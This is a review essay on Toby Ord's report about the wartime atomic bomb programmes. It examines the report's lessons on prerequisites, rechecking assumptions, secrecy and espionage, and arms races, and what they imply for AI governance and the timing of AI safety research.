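# Toby Ord's "Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb" and what it implies for AI governance

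## The report and how it reasons from one historical case

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by Toby Ord, is a 46-page study of how five countries tried to build an atomic bomb between 1938 and 1945, and how one succeeded. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute for AI policy, published it in November 2022. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, writes mainly on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He wanted a reference case for what he calls a transformative technology, "one that changes the shape of human affairs", and had AI in mind, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

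Most of the text is history. Ord covers the steps a country had to complete to build a bomb, the money and labour the Americans spent, secrecy, spying, the accuracy of early estimates, the bombing of Japan, the scientists' attempts to steer events, the influence of individuals, and a wartime worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The last chapter collects smaller lessons. He mostly stops at August 1945 and leaves the Cold War for another study of about the same length.

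Ord probably wrote most of the report about six years before it was published. He converts wartime costs into 2016 dollars, consulted the web pages he cites between January and March 2016, counts a 2015 conference among "recent discussions" of AI safety, and cites nothing later than 2016. This evidence doesn't prove when he wrote any particular passage, but if most of the draft is that old, he was writing about AI before anyone had built large language models like today's.

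### The history in brief

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938 (on 19 December, according to the historian Horst Kant, one of Ord's sources). If each split causes more than one further split, the result is a chain reaction that grows exponentially. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of that possibility in 1933.

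There were two routes from there to a bomb. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. A country could separate out the uranium-235, which took enormous factories because the two kinds are chemically identical. Or it could run natural uranium in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into a new element, plutonium, that chemists can extract. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. The candidates were graphite and heavy water, which is water with a heavier form of hydrogen.

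- December 1938: Hahn and Straßmann discover fission.
- April 1939: German officials hold a secret meeting on fission and start a project.
- August 1939: Szilard and Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt by letter.
- Early 1940: Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimate that a bomb needs pounds of uranium-235 and not tons.
- July 1941: the British MAUD report judges a bomb feasible.
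- 1942: the German Army hands its project over to civilian bodies.
- September 1942: General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American effort, now with top priority.
- December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- July 1945: the Americans test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: they bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan announces its surrender on 15 August.

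Ord uses "the US programme" for the whole American effort, which lasted about six and a half years, and "the Manhattan Project" only for its last three years.

### Why the bomb, and how far to trust it

Ord finds the bomb a useful case because the people involved knew from the start how much was at stake, so we can study how they planned for it. Historians have also studied it so closely that we know which strategies worked. And all five major powers of the war (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) tried to build a bomb, which he calls "something of a natural experiment".

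The report's hedge, "something of", is about right, because the five attempts were not independent and so are weaker evidence. British scientists corrected the Americans on a basic point of bomb design and later joined them, and the Soviets learned a good deal through espionage. The programmes also differed in money, raw materials and closeness to the fighting, so when two of them diverged at some step, it is not obvious which difference was responsible. The comparison is most useful for single steps, where it can at least show that one team found something an equally able team missed.

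Ord acknowledges that the next case will differ from the atomic bomb. The world is not on the brink of total war. The new technologies are not weapons, so he hopes for less of an arms race. Companies, and even open academic groups, may do the work that governments did in the 1940s. Chance also plays a large part in such a project, so a second run might come out differently even under the same conditions. He offers the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map.

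Near the end, Ord warns against overfitting, which means reading too much into the quirks of a small sample. He suggests also studying the space race, the codebreaking at Bletchley Park, radar, the sequencing of the human genome and, as examples of technologies that developed less dramatically, the green revolution and semiconductors. He did not make those comparisons, so a reader cannot tell which of his lessons would hold in those cases.

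### The diagram of prerequisites

Ord's main analytical tool is a one-page diagram of everything a country needed in order to build a bomb. He stacks boxes vertically where a country needed all of them, and sets them side by side where any one would do. The picture therefore amounts to a logical formula, and its top level comes to this:

bomb = fission AND chain reaction AND major political commitment AND (uranium-235 bomb OR plutonium bomb)

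Major political commitment means a government's decision to fund and prioritise the work at the scale needed to finish it. Each type of bomb then opens up into further conditions. A plutonium bomb required the idea, the plutonium and a difficult new way of setting it off, and the plutonium in turn required:

plutonium = efficient reactor layout AND (graphite reactor OR heavy-water reactor) AND a running reactor AND chemical separation

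At the lowest level, a graphite reactor required an understanding of graphite, a supply of graphite and a supply of uranium.

Ord also shades each box by difficulty. Almost every major power could complete an "easy" step in under a year, while some failed at a "medium" step or lost years on it. A "hard" step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. An "extreme" step took many years of worldwide research, or the largest industrial project anyone had undertaken. He judged each step's level from how long it took, how many programmes failed at it and the details of the case.

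Drawing the programme this way shows how much a mistake matters. A failure on an "and" box stops everything above it, while a failure on one side of an "or" only removes an alternative and leaves the programme less room for further failures. Ord admits that he leaves out the order of the steps, and looser connections such as the help that reactor experiments gave to the uranium bomb. He does not discuss a further weakness, which is that if failed programmes help to set the difficulty of a box, putting a failure in the wrong box makes that step look harder than it was. Something like this seems to have happened with German graphite.

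### What went wrong with German graphite

According to Ord, German physicists mismeasured how well graphite works as a moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. That left heavy water. Germany captured the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it. In the diagram, the small error about graphite removed one of the options joined by an "or", so the whole reactor programme depended on one vulnerable supply. British physicists had made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it, while the Germans, Ord writes, "never found out".

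This was the standard account for decades. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941, and after the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in different countries, still gave "Bothe's error" as the explanation.

This account now looks wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) went back to the German wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. A few months after Bothe's test, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen rechecked the same make of graphite and found boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. But when the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, its reviewers knew about the boron and still rejected graphite, because they thought it "practically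 impossible" to make carbon any purer.

The American experience makes that decision look even more reasonable. Fermi ran nearly the same test within two weeks of Bothe and got the same puzzling result, and by February 1941 Szilard was writing that other moderators seemed more promising. The Americans got usable graphite largely through luck. A Pennsylvania firm had come across unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, and physicists who visited in the winter of 1941–42 recognized its value. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Park and colleagues find that Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high. But the Americans relied on the same faulty input, and even with the error corrected, German graphite was still too impure.

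Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, went further. They modelled the final German experiment, from April 1945, and calculated that it needed about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water that it had. Germany did not possess that much of either. They conclude that neither a graphite reactor nor a heavy-water one would have worked with German materials. Their calculations contradict Ord's claim that the Germans were "very close to criticality" (a self-sustaining reaction) by early 1945.

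Historians of the project had other explanations for its failure in any case. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) summarises the view of Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, that the scientists did their best, but a new wonder weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and the Army withdrew in early 1942 when it needed quick results. *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's latest book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes.

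Manfred Popp disputes Walker's claim that the scientists really tried, but he has changed his mind about graphite. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) called the choice of heavy water "not scientifically compelling" and cited letters from 1947 in which Siemens, the manufacturer, said that purer graphite would have been no problem. By 2026 Popp and colleagues were calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct" and the choice of heavy water correct too, which goes slightly further than what Park's group found. They also date the Army's choice to May 1940, eight months before the measurement they say it was based on, and this discrepancy still needs to be explained.

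If the revision is right, the Germans failed at acquiring suitable graphite, which Ord rates as a relatively easy step, rather than at understanding it. The graphite route in his diagram is closed either way, but a second measurement would not have produced cleaner coke, so German graphite is at present a poor example for his lesson about unchecked assumptions. Most of the technical case for the revision comes from one group of researchers, so this assessment could change again.

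### Rechecking key assumptions

Ord concludes that teams should recheck the assumptions that led them to rule out a path, and the Soviet case supports this better than the German one. Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor would use a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1940 they correctly worked out that such a mixture needs enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. They had not considered whether another layout might work. In 1943 they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium, and they then found the efficient layout almost at once. Szilard had taken only days to find it in July 1939.

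The Americans also had a blind spot. For two years they thought of a uranium bomb as using slow neutrons, until the British told them that such a bomb would fizzle. Ord also cites the gas centrifuge, a method of separating uranium that the wartime teams abandoned and small teams made work after the war. He thinks the wartime teams missed only minor improvements. Popp and colleagues disagree and credit the modern centrifuge to decades of international collaboration and a long programme of materials research.

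When a team wrongly drops a good option, the mistake lasts because nobody is still working on the option and could discover the error. If a team keeps working on a hopeless option instead, somebody eventually notices that it keeps failing. In Ord's clearest examples, the correction came from outside the team, from an ally or a spy.

Hindsight makes this advice look easier to follow than it is. A wartime project rests on hundreds of assumptions and can't remeasure them all, and Ord gives no rule for choosing which to recheck. A workable rule would probably be to repeat the tests that are easy to repeat and that led the team to rule out a whole line of research.

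### Is AI too different from the bomb?

Many people think the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is a mistake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Ord's, and also describes the critics' objections. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology changes fast and unpredictably. Ord had already conceded the point about companies, but he says nothing about detection.

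Hatz replies that some uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be very alike. Some authors borrow concepts. One proposal in her sample adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dares to strike first, to a world where rival states could attack each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from the history, and she cites Ord on the failure of wartime secrecy as an example. Still others use the history to widen the range of policies they consider. In the 1940s serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI can at least be discussed. Hatz thinks even a mismatch can be informative, because it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

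That is a decent answer to anyone who rejects the comparison altogether, but it helps less with any particular lesson. If both similarities and differences count in the analogy's favour, it is hard to see what would count against it, and one still has to ask, case by case, whether what mattered in 1943 is present now. Her sample is also skewed, since she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Some of these uses need more accurate history than others. A failed plan from 1946 can still widen people's sense of what is possible, but a warning depends on an accurate account of what went wrong, and the wrong account of German graphite lasted for about seventy years.

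Ord writes little about AI. It comes up on five of the 46 pages of *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, and not in the summary on the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the report. On page 1 it is one of three example technologies. On page 33 he asks how much one person could do to reduce the risk of catastrophe during a transition such as the arrival of advanced AI. On page 40 he uses AI to illustrate two meanings of "conservative", since the conservative assumption for AI researchers is that progress will not be faster than expected, while for safety researchers it is that progress will be faster. On page 42 he mentions the worry that competing AI teams might cut corners on safety, then returns to the 1940s. He says what people working on AI ought to do only on page 21, and he draws that advice from the history of Soviet spying.

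## Secrecy, spying and the case for early AI safety work

Ord advises AI researchers to work on safety while they build more powerful systems, rather than waiting until just before those systems become dangerous. His reason is that secrets leak. Whether the 1940s support this argument depends on what kind of secret leaks. A government deciding whether to pay for a bomb mostly needed to know that one was feasible. Its physicists needed a few key ideas, such as the use of plutonium, and its engineers needed detailed designs. All three kinds of secret eventually leaked from the Americans to the Soviet Union, but some leaks mattered much more than others.

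### Szilard's campaign against publication

Szilard had worried about nuclear secrets since the early 1930s. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. The patent neither hid the idea nor alerted the military, and *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves open which of the two he intended.

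Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939, after the news of fission. The urgent question was whether fission releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. He and Fermi were working on it at Columbia University, and so was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used archives to reconstruct what happened next, and much of it was confusion. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that he might cable later to propose secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, about other things, and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they published in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

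The cable finally went out on 31 March. It proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported Szilard's circle, which soon won over a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*.

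The French refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. They had also probably seen a news release that wrongly suggested the Washington group had beaten them to the result. On 22 April they published a second paper, which estimated three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and a week later German officials held their secret meeting.

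Weart's view that the campaign came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Few laboratories could do the neutron measurement, so a pact might have gained some months, but probably not years.

### The New York vote and the unilateralist's curse

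Ord uses an episode from that March to illustrate how to avoid the unilateralist's curse, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action happens, so risky actions happen too often even if everybody means well. They suggest that the parties pool their estimates and take the median, or vote.

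Suppose publishing would be a mistake, and each of five physicists has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring it. If any one of them can publish, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Under majority vote at least three of them have to be wrong, and the chance falls to

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%

This assumes that the five make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same bad calculation, they are right or wrong together, and both figures become 20%. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb was unlikely for many years, partly because they all pictured one made from tons of natural uranium, so polling them would not have corrected the mistake.

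The actual vote was among three people. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller wanted to hold back the Columbia results, while Fermi wanted to publish but gave way to the majority. Ord credits him with escaping the unilateralist's curse. By Weart's chronology, though, the meeting took place about 19 March, when the first French paper was already out. Once Fermi heard of the paper, he saw nothing left to protect, and the decision passed to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who chose to publish after the French team refused the pact. A vote in New York could not bind the team in Paris, and majority rule only works if everyone able to act takes part and accepts the result.

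The curse is not a general argument for secrecy either. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 study, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors gave one reason to go along with the group, which other reasons can outweigh. They did not try to settle whether people already publish too much or too little.

### What the withheld papers achieved

Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940. He held back his own calculations for a reactor. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on how a reactor could make the element we now call plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it. In June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published their discovery of neptunium, which decays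 into plutonium. Protests over their paper helped the physicist Gregory Breit persuade journal editors to send him uranium papers before printing them. Physicists ran this censorship without the government.

Probably none of this hurt Germany much. Ord writes that withholding the graphite result "probably forced" the Germans to rely on heavy water. His note to that passage weakens the claim, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. A paper signed by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss. But if the Germans' real problem was impure graphite, as recent work suggests, the American result would not have given them purer graphite, and at most they would have learned that it was worth a lot of money.

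Turner's paper is a similar case. Ord thinks that publishing it would probably have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs. But he also says that the Germans worked out the idea in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and the British did so in early 1941. The Soviets missed it until their spies reported it in 1943. They went back and read the neptunium paper only after that report gave them a reason to, although any physicist could have read it for almost three years.

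MIRI seems roughly right to conclude that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", given the odds at the time, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

### The secret that a bomb was feasible

Ord calls the bomb's feasibility "a single bit of information", and a very valuable one. No government could tell whether a bomb would take years or decades to build. He compares the decision to pursue one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. A country that knows the bomb works can spend heavily without fearing that it will get nothing back.

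The Soviets at first assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, intelligence reports changed their minds after Germany invaded in June 1941. American censorship gave them a further clue. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography of the physicist Georgy Flerov, describes how he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Ord dates this realisation to 1940, but both the biography and the Nuclear Museum's timeline of Flerov's life put the letter in 1942, so Ord is probably two years too early. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed every government that such a weapon could be built.

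Six days after Hiroshima, the Americans published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves knew that thousands of people would soon leave and start talking, and he wanted to make clear what they could say and what they could be imprisoned for saying. Smyth wrote in his preface that secrecy had made him leave out many interesting developments. Critics at the time thought that even the outline gave away too much, because it showed a rival which methods had worked. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites, thinks these critics were more right than Groves. The Soviets used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for new engineers.

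Officials also tried and failed to retract a sentence on "poisoning", a build-up of fission products that had nearly stopped the big American reactors. The sentence appeared in the first version, and they cut it from the second. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the missing sentence alerted them to the problem. The surviving evidence shows that the Soviets had both versions, but not that the deletion alerted them. In 1948 an American physicist, Arnold Kramish, found the deleted sentence in the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the second version.

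### What the spies sent

Ord's chronology of the main leaks runs as follows.

| Date | What the Soviets learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the MAUD report | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister |
| Early 1942 | The US, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for bombs | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme |
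| March 1945 | Implosion, the method for setting off a plutonium bomb, was worth pursuing | Unknown |
| September 1945 | Details of two key parts of the implosion bomb | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory |
| October 1945 | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but by one Soviet estimate they supplied about 10,000 typed pages. Groves's security staff tapped phones and opened mail, yet Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that they "caught not one spy at Los Alamos". They had other priorities too, as Groves worried a great deal that Congress would discover how much he was spending. The FBI and Army intelligence divided the hunt for spies between them and didn't get on. The project also needed the best scientists it could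 find, and a fair number of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thought they could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, a saving of two to three years. Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because they checked everything the spies sent, though he grants that they "saved much uncertainty". Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to quantify. These estimates are informed guesses, but checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so a saving of a year or more looks more likely than no saving.

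Most historians now think that "Perseus", one of the key spies on Ord's list, never existed. He was supposedly an unknown physicist who passed on 237 summaries of secret papers in the spring of 1943. If those summaries did reach Moscow, somebody else sent them. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, explain that Soviet and later Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Theodore Hall, a real spy at Los Alamos whom the public did not yet know about. Ord relied on a book from 1995, the year the US government released the decoded Soviet cables that exposed the story.

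Klehr and Haynes also identified a spy who is missing from Ord's list. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician with training in electrical engineering, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and secretly defected in 1952. Nobody knows what he passed on. His contact boasted that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but according to a 1947 KGB message, his group had hardly done any spying. The FBI learned about him only after he had left the country, and the public only in 2019. A list of known spies leaves out any who were never discovered, so the record may understate how badly security failed.

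### Ord's argument about AI

When Ord wrote, some people proposed building more powerful AI first and sorting out safety and control just before it reached strong general intelligence. He objects to that plan in three steps:

1. Even if an AI group were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years.
2. Rival teams would then be only just behind.
3. The leader would therefore have almost no lead time to spend on safety at the end.

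Hence safety research "needs to happen concurrently with direct AI research".

The first step holds up fairly well, although the range is less precise than it looks. The MAUD summary reached the Soviets in two months. Information about plutonium took almost three years counting from Turner's paper, or about two counting from early 1941, when chemists first isolated it. Both leaks came from outside Los Alamos, since Cairncross was in London and Fuchs was still in Britain. The laboratory's record on secrecy is worse, because the Soviets had a detailed account of the implosion bomb about three months after the first test.

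Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and they could draw on communist sympathisers all over the West. He replies with a guess that spying will keep working for those who choose to use it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests other motives that could replace communism, including nationalism, a belief that software should be open, and money. Money would probably matter more than it did in the 1940s, because companies do most AI research and a corporate spy risks less than an atomic spy did. The study also gives reasons to think spies would achieve less. Some of what a good researcher knows, such as which problems are worth trying, is hard to write down and so hard to steal. And if progress comes mainly from scaling up existing methods, there may be no single idea as valuable as implosion was.

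The atomic bomb fits the second step of Ord's argument badly. The Soviets had the detailed design by October 1945 but took almost four more years to test a copy, on 29 August 1949. Britain needed no spies, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it still didn't test a bomb until 1952. Most of the work was in making the uranium or plutonium, and the United States and Britain had made that harder by buying up about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Ord lists the dates of these tests directly below his argument but doesn't mention that they count against it. His dates for the hydrogen bomb fit the argument better, though by then the Soviets had the industry as well as the ideas. The Americans tested one in 1952 and the Soviets in 1953, or 1955 if one leaves out a test that got most of its power from fission.

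Computing power may play the role in AI that factories played in the atomic bomb projects of the 1940s. A team that steals a training method still needs chips and electricity to use it. But a trained AI system consists of its model weights, the numbers it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the system without having to train it. Atomic spies could offer nothing comparable. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviets, gave them 162 micrograms of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 300 million times as much. Someone who stole the weights would still need computers to run the system on a large scale, and more computers and know-how to train the next one. A single theft might therefore erase a lead immediately, but the thief might soon fall behind again.

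This makes securing weights more important than keeping ideas secret, and it also affects plans to hold rivals back by restricting their access to chips. Western control of uranium ore would have been more effective if the Soviets hadn't learned about plutonium, which let them use poorer ore. According to the 2021 study, controls on chips and on information are likely to depend on each other in the same way.

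A rival can also catch up without breaking in. It can train its own model on a better model's answers to paying customers, a technique known as distillation, which passes on some of the better model's ability. It can also read published research, hire people, or have the same idea independently.

These routes make Ord's second step more plausible for AI than it was for the bomb, because copying a finished system or learning from its answers skips part of the slow, expensive work.

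The lead may sometimes be long, though. If a laboratory guards its weights well and doesn't release its strongest system, rivals can't copy the weights or query the system, so they would need the computing power as well as the ideas to build their own.

The third step depends on how long the safety work takes and whether the leader would use its lead for safety. In a formal model of a technology race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the risk is highest when rivals know about each other's projects and the leader is only slightly ahead. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a very uneven race is sometimes more dangerous, because a team that is far behind may see no way to win except by taking extreme risks. A commenter on the 2021 study pointed out that if secrecy keeps everyone from knowing how far along the others are, the leader doesn't know it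 is leading and can't safely slow down. Hatz cites work on the 1940s arguing that secrecy can also damage the trust rivals need to cooperate.

### Whether the conclusion needs the leaks

Even if no ideas leaked, rivals could still be close behind, because capable teams tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, as the Germans did with plutonium. Ord's argument depends on the lead being short, whatever the reason. A lead of a few months is probably too short for much new safety research.

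If the leader were four years ahead, as the Americans were in 1945, it could stop near the end and work on safety, so Ord's statement that such research "cannot wait" would be too strong. Starting early would still be sensible, because some research takes years however many people work on it, the leader may not recognise when it is near the end, and AI systems can do harm long before they reach general intelligence. But researchers can properly test some safety methods only on systems close to the dangerous ones, so part of the early work will go to waste. It therefore makes sense to keep some effort for later, which Ord's advice allows.

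So the case for early safety work holds even without the first premise. Early work is prudent when the lead is long and close to necessary when it is short. Ord also treats a leak only as a loss to the leader, which is less true when the leak is of safety research. A company that fears its rivals will cut corners on safety has good reason to share its safety methods with them, and it can only do that if it develops those methods before the rivals need them.

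## The race with Germany and the state programme it produced

By 1945 the United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival, but its government had barely tried to build a bomb during the first half of the war. Germany and Britain both acted sooner. American scientists feared a German bomb from the beginning, but that fear alone led the government to set up only a small committee.

### From Einstein's letter to Groves

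The letter from Szilard and Einstein reached Roosevelt in October 1939. He set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. When the MAUD report arrived from Britain in 1941, Briggs filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He took the results straight to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and both men pressed Washington to act. Szilard later said that Congress should give Oliphant a medal for intervening.

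Ord says Briggs held the report back for five months, which is hard to fit with the other dates. The British finished it in July, and *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) dates Roosevelt's approval of the atomic programme to 9 October 1941. Ord dates the start of major political commitment to September 1942, when Groves took charge. The Americans spent about $15 million in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

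The scientists feared Germany throughout, but before the MAUD report of 1941 they could not show the President a credible case that a bomb would work. The United States also entered the war that December, so the report was not the only reason for the state programme.

### What the bomb cost

The US programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The country spent that much on the war as a whole every nine days. The total was 0.75% of one year's GDP, and about half of it was spent in 1944, which gives Ord's peak of 0.4%. (Elsewhere he puts the peak at a two-thousandth of GDP, which must be a slip.) The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand. Conditions were bad and many people quit, so about half a million worked on the project at some point.

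The British had expected something far cheaper. Ord compares the MAUD estimates for a uranium bomb with what happened:

| | MAUD report, 1941 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Explosive power, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | About 13,000 |

The plant therefore cost more than 40 times the estimate, and the running cost was about 70 times the estimate. Part of the gap in running cost arose because the Americans put five or six times as much uranium-235 into each bomb as the British had expected. Per kilogram, the running cost was roughly 13 times the estimate.

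These mistakes may have helped the project. Nobody knows whether either government would have backed a plant in 1941 if the estimate had been an accurate $870 million. Ord similarly suggests that if the Americans had foreseen how hard implosion would be, they might have abandoned plutonium, which ended up serving them very well.

### Insight, grind and parallel routes

Ord divides the work into insight, where a few very talented people can make sudden progress, and grind, which takes money and lower-skilled labour. A budget is a poor measure of insight. Scientific work made up only 8% of the cost, but no country could have found many more first-rate scientists during the war at any price. The United States had unusually many, partly because of its universities and partly because Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe.

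The uranium bomb had a fairly simple design, and most of the money and labour went into separating the uranium. The plutonium bomb's material was much cheaper, but the hard part was implosion, which Ord thinks the Americans could not have mastered in time without three particular experts.

The Americans pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at once, and tried several ways of separating uranium. If two routes each have an even chance of success and don't depend on each other, trying both raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to 75%. Doing so was expensive, as the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb and its plants yielded fewer weapons, but the programme was shorter of time than money. The two projects also competed less than one might expect, since scientists could move to plutonium while the uranium factories did their slow work. Late in the war, the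 engineers found that the separation methods worked best at different stages, so they used them in sequence.

Ord is impressed that the two bombs were ready within three days of each other after three years of work, which he attributes partly to coincidence and partly to excellent timetabling. But three days is the gap between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Americans had already exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. The planning was still very good, but these dates don't show that it was accurate to within 1%.

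### The British alliance

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Britain lacked the industry to make the material for a bomb itself, but it was ahead on theory, and in 1943 it sent scientists to Los Alamos. Groves called British assistance "helpful but not vital", but he also said that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Both could be true if the British contributed more by getting the Americans started than by working at Los Alamos.

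The alliance had its problems. The British mission included the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Belfield notes that the Americans later cut Britain out.

Ord suggests that similar mergers could help in races towards other technologies. His evidence is that this merger produced a bomb sooner, but faster development is not always desirable. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the better argument for a merger is that it leaves fewer rivals with a reason to cut corners.

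### Was it right to race?

Otto Frisch said after the war that he and Peierls reported their 1940 calculation rather than keeping quiet because they were at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German had probably had it too. Their memorandum to the British government argued that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another one, even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

Ord finds this reasonable. He accepts that racing probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, because signs of American work encouraged the Germans. But the scientists' worst fear was that only Hitler would have a bomb, and an American bomb guarded against that.

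He goes further and calls the German threat serious "with hindsight too", partly because, he says, Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. This part of his case has not held up well. Popp and colleagues estimate that the rocket cost about two billion marks and the bomb about two billion dollars. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, the rocket cost less than half as much, though the burden on each economy was similar. The rocket also improved on known technology, and its builders relied on some 60,000 forced labourers and concentration camp inmates, a third of whom died. The German nuclear project received about 10 million marks during the whole war.

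Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started". They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and might have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. Even that may overstate Germany's chances, given the more recent finding that German reactors could not have worked with the materials available.

Belfield argues that the race rested on a factual mistake. German leaders considered a full bomb programme in 1942 and declined, mainly because it would take three or four years and divert labour and materials from more pressing military needs. He thinks the main effect of the scientists' campaign was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

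Ord pairs this case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts thought the Soviet Union was building hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty.

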